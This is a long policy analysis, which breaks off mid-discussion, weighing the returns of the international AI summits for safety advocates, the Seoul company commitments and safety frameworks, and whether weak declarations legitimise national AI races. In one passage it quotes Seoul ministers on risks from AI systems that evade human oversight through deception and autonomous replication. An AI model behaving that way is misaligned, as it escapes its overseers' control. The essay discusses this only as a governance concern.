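# Should AI safety advocates invest in AI summits? The returns, the risk of legitimizing national races, and the alternatives

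## What are the AI summits, and what does investing in them mean?

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, AI companies and invited outsiders discuss how to handle artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have since held summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and Switzerland will hold the fifth in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. All four summits so far ended with a declaration, a political text that countries endorse but that does not legally bind them.

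Safety advocates have to decide before the Geneva summit how much effort to put into it. The term here covers organisations and individuals outside government who work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as campaigners, policy institutes and researchers who advise ministries. A group with ten staff can send three of them to Switzerland and spend the spring pressing governments over the wording of a declaration. It can also use those months to work on a bill in a national parliament, cooperate with a handful of like-minded states, or develop technical ways for one country to check that another is keeping an agreement. Few groups can do all of this properly. Outsiders have only a short time to change a summit text, and that time tends to end before the summit opens, so it helps to know how the text is produced.

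### The four summits so far

Governments have published the summit texts with their lists of endorsers. The Bletchley text is in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and the Seoul text is in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which also contains a longer statement by ministers. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement, and the Embassy of India, Belgrade, published the Indian one as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The British purpose in the table comes from the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), where "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The Indian purpose comes from Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, who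 described it to a reporter for Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* the week before the event.

| Summit | Host's stated purpose | Endorsing states | US | China | UK | Severe risk in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 1–2 Nov 2023 | Next steps for the safe development of frontier AI | 28, plus the EU (New Zealand joined in Oct 2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible catastrophic harm; problems of control; cyber and biotechnology |
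| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals | Leaders: 10, plus the EU. Ministers: 27, plus the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Leaders: nothing specific. Ministers: help with chemical or biological weapons; systems that evade oversight |
| Paris, 10–11 Feb 2025 | Advance the public interest and bridge digital divides | 58, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | None; only risks to information integrity |
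| New Delhi, 16–21 Feb 2026 | Empower people and promote innovation; present India as AI provider to the world; widen access to computing power, data and algorithms | 86 on 21 Feb, 89 by 24 Feb, plus two organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | None; only "potential security aspects" |

News outlets printed different totals for the New Delhi Declaration depending on the date. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gave 86 countries and two international organisations on the day of publication. The two organisations are the EU and IFAD, the UN's fund for agricultural development. Three days later, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The embassy's copy lists 87 states, including Bangladesh but not Costa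 Rica or Guatemala, so it reflects only part of that update. Sources also differ on Paris, where Climate Action counted 61 countries, three more than the Canadian list.

The number of endorsing states roughly tripled in a little over two years, while the language on severe risk became sharper in Seoul and later disappeared.

### How a summit text is made

The host chooses the subject and writes the first draft, and outsiders can reach the host early. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI governance. Sunak announced one the next month. For India's summit, the organisers set different priorities. One of their seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI,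 and Singh told Transformer that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park".

The states then negotiate a declaration. For New Delhi, the timetable is unusually easy to follow because European Union documents record it. The Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) records a notice, dated 15 January, that the European Commission intended to start talks on a declaration it would endorse for the EU. On 10 February, national delegates in Brussels received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). On 13 February, three days before the summit opened, the Council circulated the declaration again, now as the text "to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union".

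The draft of 10 February differs from the declaration India eventually published only in a few slips of grammar and in its list of endorsing countries, which still read "A", "B", "C". According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), people widely expected the declaration on the Friday, but it came out late on the Saturday, with both the United States and China endorsing it. Countries were still signing on in those last days, but the wording was already settled, so an advocate who arrived in Delhi hoping to improve it was about a week late.

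Paris gave outsiders far more time. A working group on AI governance, with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, met for seven months before the summit. Its co-chairs, Abhishek Singh and the French diplomat Henri Verdier, wrote in their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the aim was to find points of consensus and map what AI governance covers and needs. Three days before the summit, the draft in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) still had one sentence about this work: "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." The final version drops that sentence, and the signatories instead "take notes of efforts and discussions" in other international forums. Neither version identifies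 the delegation that wanted the change.

Such cuts result from what diplomats call consensus, under which a meeting adopts only what no participating state blocks. The rule is looser at the AI summits, because a state that dislikes a text can decline to sign it while the others go ahead. The United States and the United Kingdom did so in Paris, as did China in Seoul, where the consultancy Access Partnership noted that it took part in the discussions but did not sign the ministers' statement. A host therefore has to weigh keeping disputed wording against losing a signatory. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, and invited Beijing over the objections of hawks in their own party. The more pointed material on testing AI models went into a separate paper, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), for ten countries, the EU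 and a group of companies, but not China. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

The Bletchley and Seoul summit statements described severe AI risks, while those from Paris and New Delhi barely mentioned risk. At Bletchley, the states wrote that there was "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent". In Seoul, ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including through deception and autonomous replication. The Paris signatories promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", the only place their statement uses the word "risk". The New Delhi declaration echoed Bletchley's wording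 but said only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and it used neither "risk" nor "safety".

Vetoes explain only part of this. Washington and Beijing both accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023, when a host who cared about the subject asked them to. By 2026 the host had other aims, and there was a new American government, whose delegate in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI outright. Someone had already left out any mention of catastrophic harm by the draft of 10 February. This matters to advocates because friendly delegations cannot defend a sentence that the host never wrote.

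Nobody enforces a summit statement after it is published. The ministers in Seoul planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier AI system would be severe, with proposals due before the Paris summit. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government described this as 27 nations agreeing to work together. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and doesn't mention what became of the plan. Its signatories commend the earlier summits and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, the best known of which are the safety promises that AI companies made in Seoul. No rule required ministers to continue the work on thresholds, and no committee held them to account for letting it lapse.

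### Bridgetown, a summit without a negotiated text

The United Nations and Barbados tried a different format outside the series, a one-day Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The hosts planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. A UN report before the meeting, Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), quoted the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, on the Secretary-General's planned proposal: "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation, but it is a framework". Countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions. Advance estimates of attendance ranged from about 150 to over 250 people. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected Chinese experts to attend.

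At the close, António Guterres, then in his last weeks as Secretary-General, called on UN member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. Its contents would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Berliner Zeitung reported that he wants states to develop the framework within a year and to include cross-border reporting of serious incidents. The newspaper found no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. The hosts did not name any donor for the fund of about three billion dollars that Guterres hopes will help poorer countries build capacity.

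The hosts' call for independent oversight of advanced models goes well beyond what 89 states could endorse in New Delhi. The hosts could include it because no delegation had a chance to strike it out, which also means that no delegation has agreed to it. Its value depends on what member states do next. The year after Bridgetown ends in November 2027, with Geneva a little past the midpoint, and a new Secretary-General will have to carry the request forward.

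### What is known about Geneva

Switzerland's summit has two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. On paper, this gives safety a larger share of the agenda than India did. Federal Councillor Albert Rosti made the announcement at AI for Good, the annual conference of the UN's telecommunications agency (NDTV, 2026). The summit will run back to back with the 2027 conference, and the organisers expect civil society groups to attend. Rosti spoke of "stable and effective processes for international dialogue". NDTV's report does not mention a negotiated declaration. The Swiss government outlined its plans in broad terms in August 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

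If the Swiss summit produces a declaration, and the timing matches the EU's calendar for New Delhi, talks on the wording would start around mid-May and end by mid-June. The host chooses the topics before then. This estimate extrapolates from one participant's calendar for one summit, and Switzerland may well work differently.

### Five ways to invest

"Investing" in the summits can mean attending them, endorsing them, advising the host, lobbying delegations, or running side events. These activities differ in cost and in how much legitimacy they lend, that is, how much they make it seem that the likely critics of a host or government are content.

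Attending a summit takes travel money and a week of staff time, and the benefit depends on how open the event is. Bletchley was a closed event where an advocate joined a small gathering with ministers and the heads of laboratories, and a critic's presence could lend the host some credibility. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an account by participants, reports that India's summit admitted 300,000 people. One visitor in a crowd that size lends the host almost no credibility, and admission alone does not secure a meeting with a minister.

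Because the host writes the first draft, advising the host is the form of investment with the most influence over the text. It also depends most on being someone the host wants to hear from. The three company heads who saw Sunak did not need a large budget. Such advice lends legitimacy whether or not the host follows it. After Bletchley, the British government told the UK Parliament that it had gathered feedback from "hundreds of UK stakeholders", a figure that includes people whether or not the government listened to them.

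Lobbying delegations is slow, skilled work. A group needs contacts in several governments and has to know what the current draft says. The EU's copies of both the Paris and the New Delhi texts were marked "LIMITE", for restricted distribution, so an outside group needs an official who is willing to talk. The work is mostly private, though, and an advocate who has lobbied for a clause in Brussels or Nairobi has no obligation to praise the final text.

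Side events need a room, speakers and months of organising, but no state can veto them. AI Safety Connect and The Future Society, two organisations that work on international AI governance, took part in discussions of safety and testing in New Delhi, and Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by an expert panel he leads. Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa and several partners planned to launch a research network on AI safety for the global South during the week. Such a network can continue its work even if the summit's declaration is weak. Side events also help the host a little, because it can cite them when critics say safety has dropped off the agenda.

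Endorsing means publicly supporting the summit or its text, and it takes almost no money or effort. The official lists include only states and international organisations, so an advocate endorses through a press statement or a supportive quotation in the host's press release. Of the five activities, endorsing lends the most legitimacy because it is public and awkward to withdraw, and a government can cite it at home. None of the other four requires it. A group can argue for a sentence about loss of control, then tell journalists a month later that the declaration is too weak to deserve support. The next host may be less welcoming to that group as a result, though it is hard to know by how much.

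## What have the summits produced that safety advocates wanted?

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for taking the summits seriously in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They argue that the series had worked for three reasons. First, it filled a gap, because the G7, the OECD and the UN deal with AI broadly and no other forum was devoted to the most capable systems. Second, the summits were held regularly, so a promise made at one fell due at the next. Third, companies and ministries gave safety more priority when heads of government were involved. Velasco and colleagues add that the summits strengthened safety teams inside AI companies. This is plausible, because a researcher who wants to delay a release can point to something the company promised a prime minister, but it is very hard to check from outside.

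Velasco and colleagues wrote this shortly before the Paris summit. They had two earlier summits to judge by, one hosted by Britain and the other co-chaired by it. Many of the thirty authors had also worked on the series, so they knew the process better than outsiders could but were partly judging their own work. Yoshua Bengio chairs the series' scientific report, and two authors worked at Google DeepMind, part of a company that had signed promises in Seoul. Organisers of earlier summits also took part in the workshop behind the memo.

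Two of their three reasons look weaker now. The summits fill a gap only while they focus on advanced AI. The memo recommended a core track for that subject and a second track for the host's other interests, but France and India made safety one topic among several. The summits have also become less frequent. Seoul followed Bletchley after less than seven months, Paris came almost nine months later, New Delhi came a year after that, and Geneva is due sixteen months after New Delhi. The best evidence for the third reason, that summits move people to act, is what AI companies promised in Seoul.

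### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, describing which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and list measures to keep the risk below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no measure could do that.

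For example, one threshold in Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published its first framework that September, according to METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and Ritchie and colleagues write that the commitments drew on all three. The frameworks therefore did not originate at Seoul, but they don't clearly show what companies would have done without any summits, because Anthropic published three months after Sunak had announced Bletchley.

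The Seoul summit set a deadline for publishing safety frameworks and brought in more developers. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counts three developers that already had a framework and thirteen more that had signalled they would publish one by February 2025. The British AI Safety Institute arranged a conference in San Francisco in November 2024 where signatories and researchers could work on the design of the frameworks, according to *Why we need AI Safety Summits* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists more signatories added in an update on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline.

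METR has kept a list of which companies have published safety policies. An early version, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is undated, but xAI's framework was still a draft at the time, so it probably shows who had published by the Paris deadline or soon after. The table compares this version with METR's count from December 2025.

| | Of the 16 original signatories | Of all 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|
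| Framework before Seoul | 3 | Four had not yet signed |
| Framework around the Paris deadline | 10, including xAI's draft | 11, including xAI's draft |
| Framework in December 2025 | 10 | 12 |

Seven of the original signatories published their first framework after the Seoul summit and by roughly the Paris deadline, some of them in the week of the Paris summit. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline.

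METR's figures also imply that all twelve companies with a framework in December 2025 had signed the commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, still had no published framework in July 2026. This suggests that signing may have led companies to publish, but companies willing to publish a framework were also more likely to sign, and both of these non-signatories are Chinese firms under a different regulator. The idea did reach China, where DeepSeek and other firms made promises similar to those from Seoul, according to a Carnegie article linked from METR's early list.

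Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would almost certainly have had safety frameworks without the Seoul summit. Of the other seven companies, some would probably have published theirs later and some not at all, so the promise made at Seoul had a real effect even though it was unenforceable.

### How well the companies kept their promises

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, published its grades nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly met every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-.

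METR's list also has six original signatories without a proper framework. Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A later version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* has the same six gaps and adds 01.AI and MiniMax, which signed later. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. In July 2026, seventeen months after the deadline, the index still recommended that Mistral and Zhipu, by then trading as Z.ai, publish full frameworks.

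The frameworks that companies did publish are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Cohere lowest at 8% and Anthropic highest at 34%. The scores are low partly because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best practices from all the other frameworks would have scored 51%, which suggests that much better frameworks were possible at the time.

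The most relevant finding for Seoul is that none of the twelve companies scored as much as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which the signatories had promised to do. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, so a company could behave better or worse than its document.

The promise to stop has weakened most. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger threshold, and that some had made a pause conditional on what competitors do. Anthropic changed its policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. The Seoul text allowed companies to change their approach as the science developed if they publicly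 explained why, so a revision is not automatically a breach. But the signatories promised to keep the risks of their own models below a threshold, and the text makes no exception for what rivals do, even if companies can argue that holding back achieves little when a rival releases an equally dangerous model a week later.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the grading penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. These are fair reasons to be careful with the grades, but they matter less for the finding on pauses, which anyone can check by comparing successive versions of a published policy. Two of the reviewers, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng, had also co-written the memo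 with Velasco, so the panel was not made up of people hostile to the summits.

Google's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over what the Seoul commitments require. Google released the model in March 2025 but did not publish its account of the safety tests until weeks later. Critics, including a group of British parliamentarians, accused Google of breaking the commitments, and Google maintained that it was keeping them. The signatories had promised to assess risks before deployment and to give the public information about how they were implementing the commitments. The text sets no deadline for publishing that information and allows companies to withhold sensitive commercial details. Google could therefore test a model before release, report on the tests weeks afterwards and still claim to have complied, and no court or regulator was responsible for settling the dispute.

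### From promises to law

Frameworks have since gained some legal force. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits developers of the most powerful models to adopt one, and signing the Code is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it.

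The Code and SB 53 resemble the commitments in Seoul, where companies promised to set thresholds at which risk becomes intolerable. Under the Code, companies define measurable tiers of risk, and under SB 53 they describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. METR prints the legal passages beside extracts from the companies' policies, and all of them follow the same plan of testing for a capability and tying safeguards to the result.

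Similar wording does not show where lawmakers got the idea. Velasco and colleagues wrote that the Code had built on the summit commitments, but the Code was still a draft then, and they had reasons to want the summits to look productive. The EU had passed the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, so developers of the most powerful models were going to face duties in Europe anyway. Officials could have taken a template directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

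Seoul probably helped politically, by making it harder for companies to oppose safety framework requirements. By the time officials in Brussels settled the Code and legislators in Sacramento settled SB 53, most of the leading Western developers had publicly agreed that a responsible company has a safety framework. A company that has promised to write one will find it awkward to tell a legislator that the requirement is unworkable. This is an inference from the order of events, and testimony from the people who drafted the Code and SB 53 would be much better evidence.

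Companies' safety frameworks no longer depend on the summits, whatever Seoul contributed. Recent summit texts gave companies no reason to expand them, but the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in Europe and the United States approached.

### The scientific report and the safety institutes

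The International AI Safety Report is the other summit product that advocates most often cite. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, saw a draft in Seoul and received the first full edition in time for Paris. It involved 96 experts and an advisory panel nominated by thirty countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN, according to Bommasani (2025). He considers it the best synthesis of the evidence available, but thinks the summits are too political, and put researchers too far in the background, for scientists to reach agreement there. His paper, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, help scientists reach that agreement instead.

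The report is useful to advocates mainly because they can point a sceptical official to a survey that many governments helped set up. How often this changes a decision is unknown and would be harder to trace than the spread of the frameworks.

The report still gets some of its standing from the summits. UK Government records show that states resolved in Seoul to support future editions, and the meetings have given it a launch date and an audience of ministers. But it has already survived the loss of an important backer. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) notes that the United States did not back the report, but Bengio still presented it in New Delhi. The report cannot do without money and staff. Bommasani estimates that the work takes more than a hundred people many months. A few governments could pay for that without a summit, though a report with fewer sponsors would carry less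 weight with the states that stayed out.

The government institutes that test advanced AI also date from around the Bletchley summit. Britain announced the first one at the time of the summit, though it was largely in place already, and the United States set one up alongside it. Ritchie and colleagues write that Sunak's government put £100 million into a taskforce on AI models earlier in 2023, at first with an emphasis on national capability and adoption. In June, as Sunak announced the summit, the government turned the taskforce towards safety and appointed the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead it. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November. The summit gave the government a reason to announce something and gave other countries an example to copy, but the money and many of the plans came first.

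The summits had less success in securing access to models. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the institute for running large-scale tests as soon as it had access to his company's model. So the arrangement could work, but only with developers who chose to cooperate.

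The institutes now run on national budgets and have their own network. A weak text in Geneva would not close any of them, but governments could still cut their institutes even if the text were strong.

### How much did advocates cause?

Even if the early summits were useful, it matters whether advocates helped bring them about. PauseAI goes furthest in suggesting that they did. It writes that its primary goal was to persuade one government to organise a summit, and that Britain announced one just five weeks after the first PauseAI protest. PauseAI does not say outright that the protest caused the announcement, but its page implies it.

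Of the sources here, the history by Ritchie and colleagues is the closest to an account from the British side, although it comes from a research centre and not the government. It describes how the summit came about without mentioning the protests. In 2018, a House of Lords committee suggested a global summit in London, mainly with ethics in mind. ChatGPT then made AI a political subject. Sunak met the three company heads in May 2023, a month before he announced the summit.

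Five weeks before that announcement is early May, so the protest and the meeting with the chief executives happened at roughly the same time, and the dates alone can't show which one led to the summit. But it would be surprising if a first protest moved a government so quickly, and the chief executives put the idea to the prime minister in person. PauseAI's claim to have caused the summit is therefore weak, though the protest may have added a little to the sense that the public was worried.

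Other advocates have a better claim to credit. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 urged developers to stop training the largest models for six months, and the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited it in the House of Commons when he argued for tougher rules. Hogarth had signed the letter before the government chose him to lead its taskforce. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The three chief executives who met Sunak that month signed it. Even if no advocates attended that meeting, they had helped make extinction a subject that company heads could raise with a prime minister.

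METR's case is the most convincing. It had worked out a specific policy, and a leading company was using it eight months before governments in Seoul needed something for companies to promise. This account comes from METR itself, but the dates support it. The summit spread an idea that outsiders had already developed and tried out with a willing company.

Advocates also used the commitments afterwards to grade companies. The Midas Project could give failing grades because the companies had signed a promise with a deadline. The Future of Life Institute includes the Seoul commitments as an indicator in its index, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the institute's survey was affecting discussions inside the companies. As evidence, he said five of the nine companies took part in 2026, after almost no interest at first. Their participation may reflect a wish for better grades more than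 safer behaviour. Still, groups could do this work without attending a summit or endorsing its text.

PauseAI got a summit, but not the treaty it wanted the summit to produce, which would have stopped the development of superhuman AI. It protested again before the Seoul summit to press ministers to attend and begin negotiations, but no treaty talks followed. Before the Paris summit, it concluded that the meeting was unlikely to lead to the kind of regulation it wanted.

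### What New Delhi added

In New Delhi, companies made new voluntary commitments on data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. Both have some value, since researchers who study AI's effect on jobs need to know what people use it for, and a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili. But a company can honour both commitments without setting any limit on the models it builds, so for an advocate who worries about severe risks, they are a much smaller gain than the promises made in Seoul.

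Chatham House, which had staff at the event, said the summit was too crowded and had too many agendas to make real progress on governance. It also wrote that each gathering since Bletchley had moved things forward. That is hard to defend on severe risk, though it may well be true for trade, access to AI or India's standing in technology. Bletchley and Seoul, less than seven months apart, led to the scientific report, the public launch of the institutes and the framework commitments. Paris was the deadline for those commitments, but the declarations from Paris and New Delhi added nothing comparable.

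Returns have therefore fallen since Seoul, and whether Geneva can improve them depends on why. If the main cause was that France and India had other priorities, a Swiss host that lists safe and responsible use as one of its two themes could bring back some of the earlier value. If it was the change of government in Washington, the Swiss can do much less about it. A simpler explanation, which fits the history of the frameworks and the British taskforce, is that governments announced well-developed ideas at the first two summits and had fewer left for later ones. Advocates can help with that before Geneva only if they have a proposal that at least one company or government is already trying out.

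## Do weak declarations make national AI races look acceptable?

Critics charge that weak summit declarations do worse than waste advocates' time, because they help a national race along by making it look acceptable. In a national race, states use public policy and money to compete to develop or host the most capable AI first. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of large technology companies, made a version of this charge a month before the New Delhi summit. It argued that legitimizing voluntary schemes can create "the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before, and it asked whether civil society should take part at all.

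A weak declaration could do this kind of harm in four ways. Each needs different conditions and would leave different evidence.

| Mechanism | How the harm would happen | What it needs | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Racing looks responsible because many states have signed a text together | A government that wants approval from people who could hold it back | Officials cite summit texts to defend their race policies |
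| Reassurance | The public and legislators think someone is dealing with the problem | People notice the summit and believe in it | Attention or legislation drops after a summit |
| Displacement | A powerless forum takes the place of one that could act | States would otherwise have agreed to a stronger forum | Governments turn down a stronger body because the summits exist |
| Co-optation | Advocates soften their criticism to keep their access | Hosts offer access that advocates value and could lose | Groups with access become milder than similar groups without it |

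### Approval

The political scientist Inis Claude described the first mechanism in *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations* (1966). He argued that governments had come to use the UN as a source of "politically significant approval and disapproval" of states' actions. An AI summit might work the same way. A minister whose parliament worries about dangerous AI could point to a declaration backed by 89 states and argue that the country is developing AI responsibly, like everyone else.

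Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation in New Delhi, came close to this argument. In his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he described his government's AI Action Plan as "a strategy for winning the AI race". He also said that the international discussion had evolved from safety to action to impact, "as this summit itself attests", and called this "clearly a positive development". So he used the summits' change of theme to support his position. But he then doubted that the change was much more than "cosmetic", and complained that too many international forums kept up a "general atmosphere of fear".

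Kratsios defended American policy by citing the size of the American industry, the quality of its products and the benefits to countries that buy them, but he did not cite any summit declaration. The New Delhi declaration came out a day after he spoke, but he could have cited the ones from Bletchley or Seoul, which an earlier American government had endorsed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI deregulation and national security, quotes companies that argue for racing by pointing to rivals. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition in which policy decisions would settle the outcome. Both arguments can be made without a summit. These are only a few, mostly American, examples, and a proper test would require searching national AI strategies from many countries for references to summit texts.

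The American endorsement in New Delhi is weak evidence that racing states want approval, because the declaration contained no duties and the United States could sign it without caring much about approval. On Friday 20 February Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, inferred that the United States would probably not sign. It had signed by late Saturday. Rejecting global governance and signing the declaration are compatible. Brookings notes that the declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, and suggests that Washington may accept this kind of cooperation while opposing binding rules.

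India had more to gain, because a host that wants to lead on AI benefits from a long list of endorsers, especially one that includes both the United States and China, whatever those two governments think of the wording. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters on the Friday that there was already a huge consensus and "we are just trying to maximize the number" of countries. He hoped for more than 80.

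The United States also looks for international support when it can choose the wording itself. In June 2026 it held a summit of Pax Silica, its alliance for securing the supply of chips and other technology, which India had joined on the sidelines of the New Delhi summit. There Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity and said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The US-led push for trusted AI supply chains includes 35 nations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026). Racing states therefore do sometimes want approval, but a state that can write its own declaration for its partners doesn't depend on Geneva for one.

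Avoiding disapproval may matter more to Washington. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in The Times that American officials had stipulated that the Paris statement should not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If that report is right, they cared enough about a non-binding text to bargain over it. The hosts did leave out existential risk, though they also had their own reasons. They kept sustainability, and the United States refused to sign. Even if a racing government never quotes a declaration that leaves out severe risks, the declaration may help it because there is nothing in the text for critics at home to quote.

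There is therefore some evidence of approval. It is strongest for hosts, and for the United States it comes mainly from one passage in a speech and a report about negotiations.

### Promoting national industries

Governments have also used the summits to promote their own AI industries, and the evidence for this is much stronger. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describes how President Emmanuel Macron used the event to showcase French technology, constantly promoting Mistral and other AI start-ups and saying France was back in the AI race. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral, had been France's digital minister. AI Now makes the same complaint from a different political position. The French organisers had made AI in the public interest a formal theme, but the lasting news coverage was of Macron boasting about French AI companies.

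Just before the Paris summit, Macron announced 109 billion euros of planned investment in French AI. The figures were larger at the New Delhi summit. Fortune reported that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India over two years. Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm Jio pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Group pledged $100 billion for data centres by 2035. The American government also promoted its AI exports, announcing a new fund at the World Bank, new export financing, and a scheme to include other countries' leading AI companies in American export packages, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

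These totals do not measure what the summit caused. Companies often save announcements for high-profile events, and some of the spending was already planned. Microsoft said it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the global South by 2030, and it had committed $17.5 billion of that to India the year before. Much of the spending will also go to data centres and to getting people to use AI, which is different from trying to build the most capable model first. Customers and computing power abroad help the leading companies, but a hospital in Kerala that buys an AI service isn't really competing to build the best model.

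The promotion would also have worked with a much stronger declaration, or with none, because the summit gave Macron the audience of heads of government, investors and journalists that he needed. An advocate who wants to avoid helping with such promotion should therefore worry about appearing on a host's stage at least as much as about the declaration's wording.

### Reassurance

People who see world leaders sign a declaration on AI may conclude that the problem is under control and stop pressing for laws. Public concern about nuclear weapons faded in a similar way after the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere.

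If this happened on a large scale, lawmaking should have slowed after the summits, but it did not slow in the obvious places. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the United States issued its Executive Order on AI just before Bletchley, which suggests that an approaching summit can give a government a reason to act at home. The European Parliament approved the AI Act four months after Bletchley, and California enacted SB 53 seven months after Paris. Work on the European law had started years earlier, so the dates don't show that the summits helped it, but they are evidence against a general loss of interest.

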